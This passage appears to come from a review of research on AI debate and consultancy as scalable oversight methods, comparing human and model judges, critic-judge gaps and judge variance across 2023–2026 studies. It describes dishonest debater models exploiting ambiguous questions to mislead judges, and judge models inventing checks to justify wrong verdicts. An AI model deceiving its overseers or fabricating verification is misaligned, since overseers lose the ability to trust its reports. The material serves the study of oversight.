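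Messing had three model judges rate 141 responses from four AI systems as safe or unsafe. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. Together these three sources account for about 73%. The total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one judge, so no single judge explains it. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself.

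These shares describe uncertainty in the benchmark's average score, not in a single verdict. Averaging over 141 responses removes much of the variation between responses, but averaging over three judges removes far less of the variation between judges. A benchmark with few judges and many items tends to have a large judge share for this reason alone. The ratings also had no answer key, so the 43.8% measures how much the judges differed, not how often they were wrong.

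The figure of less than 0.5% also doesn't show that protocols are unimportant, because Messing required all versions of the instructions to keep the same task, rubric, answer format and scoring method. Switching from consultancy to debate is a much larger change than this rule allows. Another analysis by Messing shows how much the rule matters. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the prompt terms together explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it broke the rule on answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%.

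Epstein varied the procedure more substantially. Two judge models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled on the same 378 actions, first by adjusting a difficulty taken from the rulebook and then by setting the difficulty freely. Each ruling gave the action a probability of success. The procedure explained 0.2% of the variance in that probability, the choice of judge 1.0%, the interaction between procedure and judge 5.6%, and the action itself 34.0%. The remaining 59.2% was unexplained.

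The method's share is so small because its effects on the two judges nearly cancel when averaged. When Opus 5 was free to set the difficulty, its average probability of success rose from 71.4% to 77.0%, while Gemini's fell from 75.3% to 67.2%. The judges also applied the instructions to adjust the rulebook differently, with Gemini keeping the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of rulings and Opus 5 in only 16.4%.

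On a different outcome measure, the ranking reverses and the method matters more than the judge. Epstein also calculated the correlation between the difficulty each judge assigned and the odds players claimed for their own actions. Changing the method moved this correlation by 0.46 for Opus 5 and 0.62 for Gemini, while changing the judge moved it by at most 0.33. The method had little effect on the judges' average generosity but a large effect on how much they relied on the players' claims. This reliance may matter more for oversight, since a judge who accepts a debater's claims too readily is easy to deceive. But the wargame has no correct rulings, so it cannot show which method would make a judge more accurate.

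### Do these results show that the judge matters more?

The size of the judge's effect depends partly on which judges are compared, so the rising curves for debate, the 43.7-point gap on LLMBar and the 73% share in safety ratings may overstate how much the judge matters relative to the protocol. Including a very small model widens the judge gap, but a developer is more likely to be choosing between models of similar ability. Neighbouring MiniMax releases are closer to that situation, and they differed by about two points at most. On an unrelated task, Khan and colleagues found a 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for model judges, which is about half the largest judge gap on LLMBar and about ten times the largest MiniMax gap.

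The choice of protocols can distort the comparison in the same way. Including consultancy with an assigned answer, which Kenton and colleagues also consider a weak baseline, widens the spread in accuracy across protocols. If an experimenter compared only debates with different numbers of rounds, that spread would be close to zero and the judge would seem to matter far more.

A stronger judge may also score higher because it already knows more of the answers. Suppose one judge scores 60% alone and 66% after a debate, while another scores 85% alone and 86% after a debate. The second judge is 20 points ahead after the debate, but it was already 25 points ahead without one. The debate raised its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 6 for the first judge. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden text, Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best judge overall but did worse with a debate than without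 one. Its high accuracy there came from its ability to answer the questions, so it is not evidence that the model was good at judging debates. A judge will not have that advantage when it supervises models on questions it cannot answer.

Prior knowledge probably does not explain everything. Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges also did better on questions about stories they could not read, where general knowledge should help little. Judges' ratings were mostly flat on questions about Wikipedia articles, where Kenton and colleagues expect models to know many of the answers already. If the curves only measured what judges knew, we would expect the opposite pattern, unless even the weakest judges knew most of the Wikipedia answers. Each dataset had only 20 questions, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

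Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had chosen the wrong answer, half on formal logic and half on common misconceptions. On the logic problems, 11 of the 12 mistakes came from the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. A more careful judge could have avoided these mistakes with the same transcript. On common misconceptions, they attributed only three of the 12 to poor reasoning or inattention by the judge. In six others, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used an interpretation that suited its answer. In two more, the honest debater argued poorly, and the last could not be settled without outside information. A better judge might have decided some of the ambiguous cases correctly, but clearer questions or a way to look up facts would have addressed the cause.

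## Do human and model judges gain equally from the same debate?

When people and models judged the same debates in 2026, people's accuracy rose by more percentage points, and several models became less accurate. Much of this difference arose because people began near or below chance, while the models could already answer most of the questions and so had more room to get worse than to improve.

### The design of the 2026 experiment

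Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exascale computing, 3D-printed organs and laboratory-grown embryo models. Each topic has a true and a false general statement, such as that scientists have captured an image of a black hole, or that they have not. Each question offers a true and a false specific statement, written so that someone who accepts the false general statement will probably accept the false specific one. For example, one question asks whether the Frontier supercomputer became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or only the first public petascale machine, which would be a thousand times slower. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources and wrote false ones of similar length and detail, but no subject experts checked them.

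Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and had no hidden text to quote from. Each had to keep its arguments consistent with its side's general statement, which stopped the debater with the false statement from rewording it into something true. There were 200 transcripts, with each debate appearing in both argument orders. The same model acted as the consultant, and the judge questioned it between rounds.

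The human judges were non-experts from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, mainly by removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. They first chose between the general statements, which classified them as grounded or erroneous, then chose between the specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate or consultancy, they gave a second verdict and confidence rating. Of the 507, 92 judged a debate alone and 80 judged a consultancy alone. The others either answered a question on a different subtopic after the debate or went on to a group discussion.

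Eight models judged the same material and gave more than 75,000 verdicts, including those in panels. In some runs, the model answered before and after the debate with no assigned belief. In others, its instructions assigned it the true or the false general belief, because models without one mostly answered correctly before the debate, leaving few errors to correct.

### How far people moved

Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.25% before, 48.75% after; p = 1.0). In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

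| Human judges | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Erroneous judges gained the most from debate but were still wrong more often than right. Neither subgroup's gain is significant after correction for multiple tests. Judges' confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73) than in debate (from 58 to 68), even though consultancy didn't make judges more accurate on average.

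Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not. They base this on a significant result for debate and a non-significant one for consultancy, and they report no direct test between the two groups. A rough calculation from their figures gives mixed results. After the exchange, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group (p of about .25). The change in accuracy over the exchange was 18.8 points better for the debate group (p of about .03, before any correction for multiple tests), but more than half of that difference comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy.

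The other four groups of people all began between 50% and 52%, so the debate group's low start may have been bad luck. If all 92 had guessed again at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which would account for half of the reported gain. But guessing again would also have turned about 19 right answers into wrong ones, and only 4 people made that change.

In two of the other groups, people read a debate and gave a verdict alone before any discussion, which makes their results a useful check. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. An imbalance that large would be very unlikely by chance. This is good evidence that debate helped these people, though the gain is probably closer to 10 points than 16.

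### How far models moved

Without assigned beliefs, only one of the eight models gained significantly from debate. The table gives the results for people and the five commercial models. The last two columns, calculated from the published data on answer switches, show how often each judge corrected a wrong first answer and how often it abandoned a right one.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
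|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

The three small open models all did worse after debate. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's fall was statistically significant.

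The models look better in the last two columns of the table than in the change in accuracy. Three of the commercial models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and none abandoned a larger share of right answers. Even Sonnet 4, which lost 6.3 points overall, abandoned right answers at about the same rate as people. It lost accuracy because it started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones. People would have lost about 4 points if they had started at Sonnet 4's level and switched at their own rates, and Sonnet 4 would have gained about 6 from the people's starting level.

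These rates also have problems. The models' few mistakes are probably on harder or more misleading questions, while many of the people were guessing, and a guess is easier to give up than a confident answer. Each commercial model also made only 14 to 30 mistakes before debate, so a few changed answers would shift its correction rate considerably. Still, the rates are evidence against a general claim that people can learn from these debates and models cannot.

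Gemma's fall has a different cause, a bias towards whichever argument it read first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama had a similar bias, with 83.3% and 42.4%. Averaging over the two orders pulled both models' accuracy towards 50%. Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. A developer using one of the small models as a judge would need to fix this bias before they could learn much about the answer from a debate.

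After debate, accuracy ranged from 47.5% for Gemma to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, a spread of 48.5 points. Sonnet 4 scored 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, a protocol gap of 2.4 points. These figures aren't strong evidence that the judge matters more, because the first is the range across eight judges and the second compares two protocols for one judge. The judges also differed by 24.7 points before they read anything, which is about half of the spread after debate. Without the small open models, the spread after debate falls to 17 points. Sonnet 4 was also more accurate answering alone than after either protocol, so including direct question answering raises its largest protocol gap to at least 6 points.

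The experiment also can't establish that debate's advantage over consultancy is larger for people than for Sonnet 4. In final accuracy, the advantage was 8.9 points for people and 2.4 for Sonnet 4, a difference of 6.5 points with a standard error of about 9. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a difference of 17 points, but the standard error is about 10. Carro and colleagues ran no consultancies with the other seven models as judges.

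### Do assigned beliefs behave like real ones?

Assigning beliefs to models brings their starting accuracy closer to that of people, since half of the judges then begin mostly wrong. With Sonnet 4, average accuracy before debate was 52.3%, close to the human level, and after debate it was 50.8%. Taken at face value, this is better evidence of a difference between people and models than the results without assigned beliefs.

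The average combines changes in opposite directions. Debate raised the accuracy of grounded Sonnet 4 judges from 91.4% to 93.4% and lowered that of erroneous ones from 13.1% to 8.1%, so both groups moved further towards the belief they had been assigned. In consultancy, grounded judges fell from 92% to 75% and erroneous ones rose from 11% to 21%, as would happen if the model often accepted whatever the consultant argued. Among human judges, both groups became more accurate after debate, and the gap between them shrank from 41.7 to 25.8 points.

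Debate's effect on erroneous judges, those with a false belief, varied among the other models. Accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 17.7% to 26.8% for GPT-4o, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. Averaged across grounded and erroneous judges, accuracy also rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 9.9 points) and GPT-4o (by 7.1 points).

GPT-5.2's result suggests that an assigned belief is not much like a real one. Without an assigned belief, the model corrected 43% of its mistakes, so it could evidently recognise a better argument on these topics. In the other runs, its instructions told it to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and to ignore its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction rather than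 failing to understand the debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may conflict.

The beliefs assigned to models in their instructions were also stronger than the ones people held. People's first answers to the specific question matched their general beliefs 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with assigned beliefs. After debate, confidence rose in people but fell in every commercial model with an assigned belief, including groups that became more accurate.

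Carro and colleagues also tried directly altering the internal activity of the small open models. They measured how a model's activations differed when it played characters likely to hold a true or a false belief, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, then kept the activations in that range while the model judged. This produced the intended answers only 58% of the time alone and 79% with written instructions. Debate did not significantly improve any of these judges, and under the combined method, erroneous Qwen judges fell from 30.7% to 4.1%.

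### What human judges believe before the exchange

Earlier experiments with people show how much judges' prior beliefs can change the task. In the first experiment to find a clear benefit from debate, the judges had almost no prior beliefs about the answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to argue and judge questions about stories that the judge had not read. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. With human debaters, judges' accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy (p = .04).

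When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues attributed debate's lack of advantage to GPT-4's weakness at arguing for false answers and finding useful quotations. A few months later, Khan and colleagues used newer models, selected the models' most persuasive arguments, and found an advantage for debate with human judges, which supports that explanation.

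Accuracy varied more between the human judges in the 2023 experiment than between the protocols. The top two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Picking out the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates their skill, but the errors also suggest that judging ability mattered. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply properly.

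*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges with strong opinions instead. The judges, chosen from 650 candidates, were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both protocols and could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

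Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference came from consultancy, which made people with mainstream views 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 39.5% of the mainstream group still gave that answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. However, the test of whether the protocol's effect depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (p = .13).

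The two belief groups also started at almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0% in the debate condition, so general scepticism about COVID-19 evidently did little to predict mistakes on these claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, grounded and erroneous judges started 41.7 points apart because the questions were designed so that a false general belief would lead to a false answer. A prior belief therefore makes someone a poor judge only to the extent that it bears on the question being debated.

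Judges can also have beliefs about the model they are overseeing. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4.

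The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not and 75% for GPT-4 alone. After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they took it to be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of those suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

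Recchia and colleagues tested something close to open consultancy, since GPT-4 chose its own answer, and did not test a full debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, they gave some participants one GPT-3.5 argument for each side and let them talk freely with the model. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who had only the conversation and 75% for the model alone. Always accepting the model's answer would have been a good strategy in both experiments, but it offers no protection against the model's mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges had no such reason to defer, because they saw two copies of the same model disagree.

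### Using models in place of human judges

Model judges are cheap, so researchers often use them to test protocols intended for people. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study that used only a model judge, warns that such judges may not reproduce human judgment well, particularly on subjective questions where prior beliefs matter. The later results suggest that whether model judges can substitute for people depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

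Results from human and model judges have so far agreed on whether debate beats consultancy with an assigned answer, but not on the size of the gap. In Carro and colleagues' study, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate for people and 2.4 points higher for Sonnet 4, although neither difference is significant. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen2.5 7B. In Khan and colleagues' study, the gap was also about twice as large for model judges as for people. A model judge could therefore help screen out poor protocols, but it would be a bad way to estimate how much a protocol would benefit people.

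Models are a less reliable guide to whether debate improves on the judge's own answer. Their accuracy before debate depends on what they learned in training, and people usually know much less. Researchers could reduce this problem by using questions that the model judge can't answer alone, such as ones about hidden texts or events after its training data ends. They should also show every debate in both orders, because Gemma's average would otherwise look like a failure to understand the arguments.

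Giving a model a human profile does not necessarily make it judge like that person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant. In debate, this raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 77.3%, or to 78.5% if the debaters also knew the profile, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But its agreement with the people fell from 67.9% to 66.1%. Without profiles, the model and the people were each right about 70% of the time, so they would agree on about 58% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. With profiles, the model's higher accuracy raises that expected agreement to about 61%. Actual agreement was therefore about 10 points higher than expected without profiles, but only about 5 points higher with them. In consultancy, however, profiles increased agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

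The studies also tested a narrow range of models. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as judges, both from 2024. The newest judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, and these were the two commercial models whose accuracy rose after debate without an assigned belief. This may be a coincidence, since the experiment included only five commercial models from three developers. Developers have since released more capable models, and a judge that already knows nearly all the answers would leave even less room to measure what a debate adds.

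## When does debate help a particular judge?

Debate helps a judge most when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge uses what the critic finds. Elasky and colleagues drew this conclusion in May 2026 from five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. They argue that the judge must also check the critic's claims instead of repeating them, but there is less evidence for this.

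### Five pairings on code and logic

The coding problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. For each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

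One model played both roles in the proposer-critic debates. The critic first declared whether it agreed with the answer and why, then both sides spoke simultaneously for two rounds. In open consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer for two rounds with no critic. The table's last column gives debate's gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
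|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

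The last two results don't prove that debate had no effect, but they make a gain of more than 3 to 5 points unlikely.

In the three pairings where debate helped, it did so mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. On the puzzles judged by Opus 4.5, the judge rejected a correct answer in 21.0% of all cases and endorsed a wrong one in 16.0% when it saw only the answer. Adding the consultant's explanation cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful endorsements to 27.7%, because an explanation helps the judge recognise a right answer but also makes a wrong one more believable. Adding a critic as well lowered the rates to 0.8% and 18.5%. A developer who trains on these verdicts should care more about wrongful endorsements, because they reward bad work, whereas wrongful rejections only withhold a reward.

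### The critic has to know something the judge doesn't

The critic-judge gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge who sees only the proposed answer. The critic is scored on whether it agreed or disagreed with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues show the gap in a chart, but it can be roughly calculated from their counts of each critic's right and wrong calls. The judges' scores below come from the same paper and from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote that June. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had itself worked through the problem.

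| Debater and judge | Critic | Unaided judge | Gap | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 85.6 | 66.1 | +19.5 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 89.8 | 71.9 | +17.9 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 74.1 | 62.1 | +12.0 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 73.1 | 79.2 | −6.1 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 73.5 | 72.9 | +0.6 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

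Only the three pairings with a large gap gained. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was about 6 points worse on these counts than the judge working alone, though Elasky and colleagues call the gap slightly negative and within the noise. A judge who trusted that critic more would probably have scored lower.

A more familiar measure, the generator-verifier gap, does not distinguish the pairings where debate helped from those where it failed, because it leaves out the judge. It compares how well a model checks answers with how well the same model produces them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers, and all of them had a positive gap, even where debate failed. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% of the programming problems and assessed about 80% of the proposed programs correctly, but its judge, gpt-oss-20B, assessed about 83%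 correctly without help.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a different judge on the same debates. They had Qwen3.5-122B judge the transcripts it had written in the first pairing, in place of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. They then repeated both sets of judgments with shorter instructions. The table gives macro-F1 on the programming problems.

| What the judge sees | 35B judge | 35B judge, short instructions | 122B judge | 122B judge, short instructions |
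|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

This is unusually direct evidence on the judge and the protocol, because both judges read the same debates. Under the original instructions, the stronger judge scored 11 points higher than the weaker one in consultancy, but their scores were within half a point of each other in debate. Switching from consultancy to debate raised the weaker judge's score by 14 points and the stronger judge's by about 3. The confidence intervals for those two gains do not overlap, so the difference of about 11 points between them is unlikely to be noise. A better judge and a critic were largely substitutes here, since either one raised the score by 11 to 14 points over the weaker judge in consultancy,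 and having both added almost nothing more.

However, a developer can't always choose between a better judge and a critic. The better judge was as capable as the debaters, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where no such judge is available. In those cases, the critic is the only one of the two improvements available.

The debate scores also stay close to the critic's own score of 85.6 whichever judge is used. The quality of oversight in this format seems to depend mostly on the critic, provided the judge follows the critic. The critic and the stronger judge are the same model, so the remaining difference of a few points between their scores probably comes from their different instructions. The critic-judge gap therefore depends partly on the protocol, not only on the models.

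### Does the judge have to check?

The second proposed condition is that the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to test rather than testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus answer questions about each of the judges' explanations, such as whether the judge had traced the program itself. The judges in the three successful pairings checked the answer in nearly every correct verdict, with or without a critic. The other two checked much less often when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

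One transcript from the Qwen3.5-122B and 35B pairing shows how a critic can help a judge who does check. The task was to write a program that builds a tree with a given number of nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. Some totals are impossible. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 + 1 + 1), from a root with two children. The proposer's program ruled out only totals smaller than the number of nodes, so for three nodes it wrongly accepted totals of 3 and 4. It passed four of the ten hidden tests.

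Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case. The program passed them all, and the judge declared it correct. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, and that the program checked for n instead. The judge worked out this bound itself and wrote a small test that neither debater had run. The program returned a tree with a total of 5 when the test required a smaller total, so the judge changed its verdict to incorrect.

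In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, by contrast, the critic correctly noted that the program would fail when the input was zero, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote a table of test cases and recorded a special rule for zero that the program did not have. It then approved the program with 0.99 confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as a typical case of a judge treating the critic's claims as testimony, but the judge rejected the critic's claim and supported its decision with an invented check. That is a different failure, and telling a judge to check more might not prevent it.

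Stronger judges also make up checks. In another debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but Qwen3.5-35B overruled them because of a bug that the line above the supposed fault already prevented. Elasky and colleagues suspect that instructions pressing the judge to find a counterexample encouraged it to make one up, so they wrote the shorter instructions.

The checking rate fell too much for sampling error to explain, even with only 51 to 89 verdicts reviewed in each group. But no person verified the reviewer's labels. The judge's checking and the critic's advantage also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show that checking matters separately from the critic's advantage. Nobody has yet observed a judge that ignores a clearly better critic, or one that carefully checks a critic no better than itself.

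Results in the June post make the second condition harder to accept. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This judge had one of the highest checking rates, yet it often repeated the critic's mistakes. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit likely comes from the critic's greater ability, with the judge mostly rubber-stamping its opinion. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, since the judge in the successful pairings scored within about 3 points of the critic, whereas a judge who checked independently might have caught enough of the critic's mistakes to do better.

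Following the critic was a good strategy in these experiments because the critic had no reason to mislead anyone. Its instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review that both participants could win. In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was less a debate than a grading system with an extra step, and that oversight researchers need to test the adversarial case. The objection is fair because the critic is an untrusted model, and if the judge mostly defers to it, the protocol is only as trustworthy as that model.

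### What the rebuttals and a second consultant add

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairings where debate helped. The judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether it read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. Rebuttals changed many verdicts by Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, turning 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, but they did not improve its macro-F1.

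Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a cheaper procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. On the logic puzzles, they estimate that omitting the rebuttals cuts the cost per question from $1.55 to $0.76 with the Opus models and from $0.49 to $0.13 with the Gemini models, excluding the cost of producing the original answer. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, where a debater may behave differently if it expects a reply.

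The gain could also have come from the extra text and computation of a second speaker. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran double consultancy, in which two consultants each defend their own answer. Adding the second consultant changed macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the Qwen3.5-35B judge (p = .24) and lowered it by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B (p = .003). With two consultants, the larger judge scored 71.7, far below its 83.3 in debate.

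More advocacy evidently did not replace criticism. The control is imperfect because the second consultant gave the judge another answer to assess instead of more information about the first answer. Elasky and colleagues call it preliminary and did not run it on the logic puzzles, where two of the three gains occurred.

### How much depends on the prompt and the score

The 14-point gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had the shorter instructions. The longer instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example, and demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program. Removing this advice raised the 35B judge's score in consultancy by 8 points and barely changed its score in debate. About half the original gain therefore came from the longer instructions lowering the judge's score in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat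 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every format, by 2 to 7 points. This was partly a formatting problem, since the program could read only 87% of the debate verdicts, down from over 99%. Debate showed no sign of helping this judge under either set of instructions. Nobody reran the logic puzzles with the shorter instructions, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also be too high.

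The choice of score is less of a problem. The researcher who questioned the format also pointed out that macro-F1 tends to favour judges who give both verdicts about equally often. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, which could lower their macro-F1 even if they were no worse at telling right from wrong. In reply, Elasky and Nakasako reported ordinary accuracy. Debate raised it by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing, compared with 1.3 and 0.6 for the two that had shown no benefit. The split was just as clear in balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so that a random guesser scores 50% however often it says "right".

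Each of the five pairings used models from the same developer, usually from the same family. Such models may give explanations that are easy for related models to follow, but they may also miss the same errors. Across the pairings, critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they saw. Since the critic was a copy of the proposer, a different model would probably have caught some of those mistakes.

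### Is there a capability threshold?

Elasky and colleagues write in the May paper that raw judge capability does not predict which pairings benefit, and in the June post that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. Both can be true if they refer to different abilities.

The paper measures raw capability by how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems and gained nothing. The threshold in the post is the point at which a judge begins to check arguments instead of summarising them, and it may differ between domains. A model can be poor at finding the rule in a puzzle but good at testing a rule that someone else proposes. The paper also acknowledges that its two conditions are themselves capabilities, though more specific ones.

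Solve rates on puzzles and programs are hard to compare. Among the three programming pairings, the judge that gained from debate was the one that solved the most problems, as we would expect if debate helped only judges above some threshold solve rate. But with only three pairings, that would happen by chance one time in three.

The post added three pairings on competition mathematics and counted five successes out of eight. One success was gpt-oss, which had failed on code. Its macro-F1 on mathematics was 68.2 in consultancy, 74.6 in debate and 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so debate avoided the harm that consultancy did but did not improve on the unaided judge. Qwen3-4B scored 57.5 in debate and 62.5 with the answer alone, and it also did worse in consultancy than with no argument. Debate clearly improved on the unaided judge in only four of the eight pairings, and the larger Qwen models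 account for two of them.

The results suggest that debate helps judges within a range of ability, those that can use the critic's argument but are worse than the critic at assessing the answer on their own. A minimum ability alone would not explain why debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3 when the more capable 122B model replaced the 35B judge.

A proper test would give the same debates to many judges, ranging from very weak to as capable as the critic. Elasky and colleagues tried a different judge in the weaker Qwen pairing, but it got stuck repeating itself so often that they did not publish the results. Until someone runs such a test, developers are safer following the paper's practical advice than either general claim. The advice is to measure whether the critic beats the judge on a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate.

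### When debate makes a judge worse

Two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had published a comparison of debate and consultancy three months earlier, in February 2026. It covered 16 conditions, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In half of the conditions, two models each proposed a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

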